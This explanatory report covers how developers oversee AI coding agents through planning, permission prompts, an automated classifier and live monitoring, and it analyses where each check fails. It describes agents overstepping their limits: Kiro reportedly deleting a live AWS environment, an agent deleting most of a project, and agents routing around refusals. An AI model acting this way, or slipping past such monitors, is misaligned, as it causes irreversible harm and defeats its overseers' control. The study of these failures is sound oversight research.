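The best description of what developers do before an agent starts comes from interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

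The study identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The interviewers asked developers what they did before, during and after a run, which the researchers acknowledge shaped the categories. But participants distinguished planning from monitoring without being asked to.

Before the agent started, some developers configured how much it could do alone, ruled out certain code libraries and described the project's dependencies. One kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file explaining the code to the agent, and called this file the most important asset of all. One worked in a sandbox because nobody could be certain how an agent would behave. Others kept the default settings, including a developer who had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

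Several participants felt they had little control over what an agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants' reliance on prompts instead of lasting instruction files. Better files may well improve an agent's work, but they are still text, so they wouldn't limit the agent the way a restricted login does. Some developers could not set the limits at all. One used an agent that another team had configured, and thought that team had probably chosen the model too.

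Joint planning started with a draft of the solution, covering its main parts, how they connect and how data moves between them. Developers questioned the draft, asking for example why it needed two classes (units of code) where one might do. When a draft kept missing what was needed, one developer wrote the crucial code by hand and gave it to the agent as a starting point. Developers also split work into small tasks they could test separately, which kept each change to a few files. One developer said this mattered because an agent once left to work alone had made an important technical decision in one part of the project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere, so the parts no longer fitted together.

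Participants found it hard to judge how much detail a plan needed. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may build a route with three fixed points when the developer wanted the break's length to be adjustable. Experienced engineers leave out much of what they consider obvious. The shop's ticket asked for retries but did not say that a customer must never pay twice, because the engineers there would have taken that for granted.

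An approved plan, like a code freeze, is an instruction that the agent might not follow. Yet in later review, many participants treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and one read only the plan and did not care what happened in between. Ruth approved a plan in which every attempt at a payment carries the same reference number. If the agent writes code that creates a new number for each attempt, customers will still pay twice even though the plan is correct. Ruth could require in the plan a test that simulates a timeout after a successful charge, which would reveal the fault.

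The interviews show what experienced people at well-resourced companies chose to do, mostly with small tasks, but not whether joint planning led to fewer faults or saved more time than it took.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of permission requests. This suggests that people use the chance to change a plan, though other explanations are possible. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they also support its case for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which was the purpose of the announcement.

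Plans may be wrong more often than permission requests, because a plan chooses among many possible designs, while many requests are for commands such as running the tests. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, 3 percent could be about right, and better models would lower the 39 percent even if people read as carefully as they do now.

Plans may also be easier to judge than commands. Ruth could spot the double charge in a sentence about retries, but she might miss it in a command that edits a file. A plan normally states its purpose in ordinary language, while a command's effect depends on where it runs and what ran before it. If that is the reason, permission prompts that explained each command's purpose and effect might get more scrutiny.

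Another possible explanation is that refusing a plan is less disruptive than refusing a command. The agent has built nothing yet and only has to write a new draft, while refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Many rejected plans may not be bad, since the developers in the interviews expected to go through several drafts. People who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or like to control the design. A team can learn which explanation applies to its own work by recording a short reason with each rejection, such as "wrong approach", "unclear" or "needs more detail".

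The rejection rate does not measure accuracy under any of these explanations. Measuring accuracy requires both the miss rate, which is the share of faults that a check lets through, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Suppose two reviewers each see the same 100 plans, of which 40 are faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans rejected, out of 40 | 35 | 15 |
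| Sound plans rejected, out of 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Rejection rate | 39% | 39% |
| Miss rate | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 40% |

Reviewer B does no better than someone who rejects plans at random, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show this. To detect it, someone has to know beforehand which plans are faulty, for example by planting faults in some of them. Anthropic reports such a test for permission prompts but not for plans.

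### When an agent should ask

A person approving a plan can correct assumptions that appear in it. An agent can also ask about an assumption directly, but each question interrupts someone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites 1999 work by Eric Horvitz that treats the decision to ask as a comparison of expected costs.

In the simplest version, the agent either asks or makes an assumption. Asking always costs an interruption, C. An assumption costs nothing if it is right and costs the rework, R, if it is wrong. If the chance that it is wrong is p, the expected cost of assuming is p × R. The agent should therefore ask when

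p × R > C, or equivalently p > C / R.

If a wrong assumption leads to 60 minutes of rework and a question interrupts someone for 5 minutes, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 5 / 60, or about 8 percent. An agent that is 90 percent sure should ask, because assuming leads to an average of 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes of rework. If the question is only what to call a column and renaming it takes two minutes, the threshold is above 100 percent and the agent should never ask.

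The threshold also depends on when someone would discover the mistake. Rewriting the retry code before release may take 60 minutes. If customers have already been charged twice, handling refunds and complaints could take 20 hours (1,200 minutes), which lowers the threshold to about 0.4 percent. Some losses, such as an unrecoverable deletion, can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and for those an access limit is safer than an estimate of p.

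The rule works only if the agent notices when it is making an assumption, and often it doesn't. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, found that in single-turn tasks the most common failure was to write code based on an unstated assumption. For example, an agent might take "clean up the data" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, and notes that agents may also ask questions that the requirements already answer.

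CONTRA's method is to write programs for two plausible answers to a question, run them on the same inputs, and drop the question if the programs behave the same way. For the shop, it would keep the question of whether a retry may create a new payment, because a customer's card would show either one charge or two, but drop the question of how to arrange the code. With a limit of five questions, the method selected useful questions better than three alternatives for all four agents in the study.

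*SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that finished their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking while they coded. Both models it tested scored higher when they asked first. It suggests that late answers may have kept changing what the agent had already understood and decided. This favours settling requirements before the agent starts, though two models are a small basis for a general policy.

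Wang and colleagues add several considerations to the simple rule. One is that the agent may be able to find the answer itself, for example in old tickets or tests. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance the answer is there, and that each search finds it half the time if it is. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of success (0.6 × 0.5). Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the chance of success falls to 21 percent for a second search and 14 percent for a third. At some point, asking a question becomes more worthwhile than searching again.

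An agent can also work while it waits for a reply, so having other work can be a reason to ask sooner. If Ruth takes half an hour to reply and the agent has half an hour of other work, asking before it starts that work causes no delay, but asking afterward delays the task by 30 minutes. Meanwhile, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

One person may also supervise several agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that pause at the same time, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a coupon can be combined with a loyalty discount. Answering a question that one agent could have resolved by searching may delay another agent that needs a person. They prove that no policy that considers each task alone is optimal, and they propose one that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each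 other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut average costs by 18 to 31 percent compared with three common rules.

Their model has separate costs for notifying a person, the answer and delay, which the simple rule combines in C. It also assumes that a person's answers are always correct. Ruth's answers might be wrong, especially if she gets 20 questions in an afternoon and answers the last few without opening the code.

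### The Cost Explorer outage

The last case involved both loose access and an agent that chose a drastic action, though Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved.

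The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let the tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person. The newspaper also described an incident involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

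Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

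Despite their dispute, both sides describe access that was too wide. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

They disagree about which cause is to blame. A role determines which actions are possible, and the person or agent using it chooses among them. If the newspaper's sources are right, the role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose it. Amazon is correct that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but none of these reports includes figures that would settle whether they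 are.

Excess permissions matter more when agents do more of the work, even if agents and engineers make mistakes equally often. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a target for 80 percent of employees to use Kiro each week. A tool that ran every week could then have permissions that an engineer rarely used by hand.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action. The public accounts don't establish whether someone had turned those requests off or approved the deletion, or whether Kiro had included the deletion in a plan. Kiro is known for a workflow in which it sets out requirements, design and tasks before writing code, so an engineer may have had a chance to read about the deletion in advance. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if nobody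 had read the plan.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This is separate from the senior sign-off on AI-assisted code that it reportedly introduced in March 2026. With peer review, a second person checks the access before anything can go wrong in production. But if the reviewer approves an engineer's access and the engineer's agent inherits it, the reviewer may never see what the agent plans to do. When the agent has its own role, the reviewer can compare its permissions with the task and refuse any it doesn't need.

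## Approving the agent's actions one at a time

After Ruth approves the plan, the agent starts editing files and running commands, and it asks her permission before some of these actions. If she refuses at one of these permission prompts, she can prevent damage that no later review could undo. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, nearly all of them harmless, and a person who has approved the last fifty has little reason to expect trouble from the next.

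### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

The model outputs a request, and the harness runs it, refuses it or asks the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares how six major coding tools handle this step. When the agent reads or edits a file with the harness's own tools, the harness can apply a rule based on the file's location. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before an edit inside the project folder, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allow it. When the agent writes a command, most of the six compare the command's text with a list of patterns to allow, refuse or ask about. Some also run commands in a sandbox and, if a command fails there, ask whether to run it again outside the sandbox.

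In one example, a user told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. Codex wrote a short script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The approval prompt displayed the whole script, so the user had to read it to approve a one-word change. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The `sed -i` command edits files directly, so this convenient option would also have approved later edits to other files.

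After an approval, the harness runs the command and passes the result to the model. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners. One had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Someone who refuses a command that reads a password file may mean that the agent must not use that file, or that it must not use the password at all. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people specify which they mean.

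### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt typically shows the command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script, for example, may contain only the script's name, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the file. To judge the request, Ruth would have to read the file and know which database the script connects to.

The prompt may also leave out earlier steps that make an action harmful. Suppose the shop lets an agent study recent orders on condition that customers' names never leave the company. The agent copies some orders into a file called `timeouts.csv`, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the payment company. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only a reviewer who remembers what went into the file would refuse.

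*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information helps with such cases. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four versions of a prompt and made 12 decisions about office tasks such as email and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
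|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts seemed to help further, but that gain could be chance because only 20 people used each version. Even the best version let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and it took twice as long to review as the short description. At 200 prompts a day, that would be nearly two hours instead of about 54 minutes. A team that wants better decisions from its prompts therefore has to show fewer of them or spend much more time reviewing them.

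### How "always allow" rules remove the check

Suppose Ruth gets tired of approving the same test command and tells the tool not to ask again. This is sensible because the tests only touch a test database. The next day she does the same for installing libraries, then for Python, because the agent writes small Python scripts all day. By the end of the week the agent can run almost anything without a prompt, so she has in effect approved commands it had not yet written. The rules may still apply when she starts another ticket on a system where they are less safe.

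Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had saved rules by June 2026, almost all of them as broad as Ruth's. According to Anthropic, that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

A permission granted for one job can stay in effect after that job ends. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the reports, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. People publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so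 the counts can't show how often a saved approval leads to harm.

Some researchers have proposed tools that learn from a user's past approvals and answer later approval requests for them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks as a preference, because people also click when they are tired or in a hurry.

Setting rules more deliberately doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the out-of-task ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved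 two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, and overall the group blocked only about 40 percent. Late in the study, Yan assigned new recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, an "ask" rule leaves the person to decide later, and they may decide no more carefully than they would have without the rule.

### What developers report about their own care

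Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other secrets to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review and action review cover different things, since a deleted folder or a password sent to another computer may leave no trace in the code.

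Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines that changed, were less likely to approve without checking when an agent asked to read secrets, read personal or confidential data, change production or deployment settings, or run destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. Developers who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

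Developers who knew of the risks were not more careful. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Something the study did not measure may still explain it. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less close review than others for six of the seven types of action. After an incident, a warning to be careful is unlikely to help much on its own.

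These answers are self-reported, and each developer decided what counted as "often" and as "close review". Respondents were recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, so the sample is not representative of developers. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a familiar, harmless command doesn't need a close look. The survey had no question about which actions people had already allowed through saved rules.

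Salerno and colleagues found a similar mixture in a survey that followed their interviews. Of 107 practitioners, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

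### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic measured how often people miss dangerous commands by planting some in an experiment that it announced in August 2026. A survey can't measure this, because people can't report a danger they failed to notice. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the command shown in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it caused no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

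The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier let through 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, so these testers would have added little as a second check.

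Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to prompts as they accumulate. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Habit may also affect code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent as reviewers gained experience.

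The experiment probably measured inattentive clicking more than how well people can review commands at their best. Testers worked in an artificial workspace, with no project to protect, no colleagues to answer to and no knowledge of a real system that might have made the command look out of place. Engineers whose own files were at stake might have refused more often, though deadlines and months of harmless prompts could have made them refuse less. In real use, Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of prompts by Anthropic's March 2026 figure and 97 percent by its August figure, but these rates don't measure how carefully people looked.

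Anthropic designed this study of its own product, and the announcement gives no false alarm rate from the study for either the testers or the classifier. The 89 percent figure alone therefore doesn't show how accurate the classifier is.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as damage to a production system, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions with automated approval. This comparison doesn't rely on the artificial workspace, but users chose their own approval mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that were not flagged.

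Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, replied the next day. He accepted that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11 percent. He was most doubtful about Anthropic's claims for its defence against prompt injection, and wanted independent confirmation of them. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. In the meantime, he preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

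### The classifier that replaces the prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works. Auto mode is the setting in which Claude Code uses the classifier instead of asking a person about each action. An action can pass through up to four stages:

1. The harness allows actions on a fixed list, such as reading and searching files, along with those that the user's narrower rules permit. It sets aside rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, which records each change to the code.
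2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

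The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong argument from the agent cannot affect the decision. Such an argument can still sway a human approver who reads the agent's explanation of a command. However, the missing information also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel a job by name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

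In March 2026 Anthropic reported error rates from two sets of real actions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of harmful ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, because it allowed some harmful actions that the fast filter had blocked. The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. The miss rate comes from only 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Nine of the 52 were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them afterward, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

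In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Suppose Ruth tells the agent to "clean up the old test data" and it deletes a table that another team uses. Her instruction could be read as consent to the deletion, but she meant a narrower job.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, suggests that misses can be far more common. Its tasks were deliberately unclear about how much the agent was allowed to affect. According to an AI consultancy's summary, auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the unauthorized actions in a set of 253 actions that changed something. The tasks were meant to be hard, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier, which shows how much the first stage matters. A team that relies on version control to catch bad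 edits needs someone to look at the edits afterward, and some important files may not be under version control.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283. Users and companies can still choose another mode. A team that relies on permission prompts should check which mode its sessions start in, because an update may have removed a human check without anyone on the team deciding to.

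### An example with 200 actions a day

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's agents ask to take 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 would be harmful. The shop can expect one harmful request every five working days. In 50 working days, the agents make 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 9,990 harmless. The table assumes that every request reaches the checker.

| Checker and source of its rates | Harmful requests let through, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,990 |
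|---|---|---|
| Person, from Anthropic's experiment and users' refusals | 8.6 | about 300 |
| Classifier, from Anthropic's March figures | 1.7 | 40 |
| Classifier, from Anthropic's August experiment | 1.1 | not reported |
| Person with the best prompt tested by Hossain and colleagues | 2.4 | about 1,415 |

For the classifier in March, the calculation is 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 misses and 9,990 × 0.004 = 40 false alarms. The first row uses the testers' miss rate of 86.4 percent. The experiment gave no false alarm rate for people, so the row uses the share of requests that Claude Code's users refuse, which is 3 percent. This is a rough substitute, because people also refuse harmless requests when they change their minds or want a different method.

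The rates come from different datasets, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the checkers. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands for its testers, whereas the 52 cases from March came from real work and probably included subtler mistakes. Hossain and colleagues used office tasks, and their reviewers knew a request might well be unsafe. The shop would have to test both checkers on the same requests to find out which suits it better.

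The calculation still shows how much false alarms matter when harm is rare. Reviewers with the best prompt would miss fewer harmful requests than the testers, but they would also refuse about 28 harmless ones every working day. Even at the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, false alarms would outnumber correct blocks by nearly five to one. False alarms matter less if the agent can find another way to do the same work, but if it can't, someone has to spend time on each one.

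### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When experimenters make targets rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which is called the low-prevalence effect. One cause is that searchers learn to give up sooner, since stopping early has nearly always been right. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

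Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones delete something. If half of all requests were harmful, about 95 in 100 deletions would be harmful, and Ruth would be right to refuse them on sight. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2 in 100 deletions would be, and she would nearly always be wrong to refuse. A deletion is then much weaker evidence of harm, so she has to investigate each one to find the bad one.

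None of the three experiments varied how often harmful requests appeared, so they don't test whether the low-prevalence effect found with X-rays also applies to permission prompts. Reviewers with the short prompt refused 45 percent of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe, and Yan's participants blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went too far when 7 of 18 did. Anthropic's testers, who each met one dangerous command in a session, refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The low figure for the rarest danger fits the low-prevalence effect, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and dangers. Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who rarely meet a violation may behave differently from their volunteers.

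If the rarity of harmful requests is part of the problem, showing people fewer harmless ones would help. In the example above, the March classifier would block about 48 requests in 50 days, eight of them harmful. If the shop sent each blocked request to Ruth, she would see about one a day and should refuse one in six. She would have time to open the files and a reason to expect a problem. Auto mode instead returns most blocked actions to the agent. Hossain and colleagues suggest a related use of human review, for cases where an automated check lacks the evidence to decide. Neither arrangement would help with harmful requests that the classifier lets through, because nobody would see them in time. The shop depends on the agent's access limits for those.

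### Which actions to leave to a person

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its own testers caught only one danger in seven. But a request to approve a production change need not be one more prompt in a long session. If a team asks for approval only a few times a week, and each request goes to someone who knows the system and has half an hour to review it, the conditions are much better than those in the experiment. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would then catch most mistakes.

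Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also want agents to stop at such points. Asked when an agent should check in, 65 percent chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent chose ambiguous instructions. Developers often wanted check-ins for problems they had already experienced. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63 percent wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20 percent of the other developers.

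Approval can wait when a person can undo the agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent doesn't need approval for each command, and the user reviews the actual changes at the end. YoloFS still requires approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual arrangement and interrupted the user less. However, YoloFS covers only files, so it can't undo an email, a payment or a command to a cloud service.

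The shop could let its agent edit code and run tests without asking, and require prompts only for actions that reach beyond the agent's workspace. A prompt to send `timeouts.csv` would state that the file contains customers' names and that nobody can take it back once it's sent. Any permission to skip later prompts would expire when the ticket closes. The shop should also log the actions that go ahead without a prompt, because otherwise it can't learn what its checks have missed. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

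## Watching a running agent and interrupting it

If the shop lets its agent edit code and run tests without asking, Ruth can still watch it and stop it. She is then on the loop, which means the agent carries on unless she intervenes. To prevent harm, she has to notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

### Time to notice, understand and act

Watching prevents harm only when

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm.

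Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the agent tests the retry code by sending thousands of payments to the payment company's practice service. The service blocks any shop that keeps it overloaded for 10 minutes, and a block would hold up every team that works on payments. Ruth looks at the session once every 15 minutes. Interrupting the agent doesn't end a test that is already running, so she needs four minutes to work out where the requests are going and one more to stop them. She therefore has to notice the overload within five minutes of its start. If it is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, her chance of stopping it in time is 5 in 15, or one in three.

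If she looked every five minutes, she would always be in time, but she would get little else done. An alert on the number of requests would let her notice within a few seconds. A display that named the service receiving the requests might cut the time she needs to understand what is happening from four minutes to one. Without an alert, that would raise her chance of being in time to 8 in 15.

Other mistakes leave her much more time, or none. If the agent writes code that gives each payment attempt a new reference number, no customer pays twice until the shop releases it, so noticing an hour late only means some rework. If the agent deletes a table, the data is gone before she can react. The deadline on the screen may also be wrong, as it was on Friday when the tool started the new servers early.

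Interrupting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If a developer stops the agent after it has renamed a function in 12 of 30 files, the program may not run until someone finishes the renaming or reverses it.

### What people see when they watch

Studies differ on how often people watch running agents. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 10 of the 12 regular agent users interviewed often watched for errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". These users, who included designers and researchers, described waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. They may have watched more because such short waits left little time for anything else.

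People who watched the agent often learned little. Most found the running record of its reasoning and actions illegible, and one missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. People who switched to another task had to keep track of both, since the agent might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment.

A running agent also produces too much text for a person to keep up with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about 10 actions, sometimes over 100, and each turn produced 2,400 words of output, which would take an average adult about 10 minutes to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents write six to nine times as fast as people read.

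Active, confident supervisors can still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success in finding defects varied widely. Ruth could likewise watch every test pass and feel sure of the retry code, even though none simulated a timeout after a successful charge.

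A better display can help people notice what an agent has assumed. Pu and colleagues built a side chat that lists the agent's decisions while it works. The 16 people who tried it switched away less and spotted gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported a higher mental workload.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise a running agent. It draws mainly on Anthropic's own records of interactive Claude Code sessions. To see how habits change with experience, it followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

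More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic thinks that with experience, people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch a larger share of problems. Someone who has turned off prompts can no longer refuse a command, so an objection that once counted as a refusal now counts as an interruption. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

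Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate. If a user has a 1 percent chance of interrupting in any minute, about 5 percent of five-minute turns and 9 percent of nine-minute turns will be interrupted, even though the user is equally watchful in both. Anthropic's later study gives some reason to suspect this. Users rated as experts in their task set off 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, although knowing the task is different from having used the tool for months.

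People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting a mistake. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 14 percent, people had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

As with rejected plans, the interruption rate means little unless the team knows how many turns it should have interrupted. Suppose new users interrupt 50 of 1,000 turns and experienced users interrupt 90 of 1,000, always for good reason. If 100 of the new users' turns needed interrupting, they miss half. If 300 of the experienced users' turns needed it because their tasks are harder, they miss 70 percent, despite interrupting nearly twice as often. Fewer interruptions can also accompany better results. Among Anthropic's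 staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds, so many turns end before an interruption is practical. The longest turns matter more for monitoring. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

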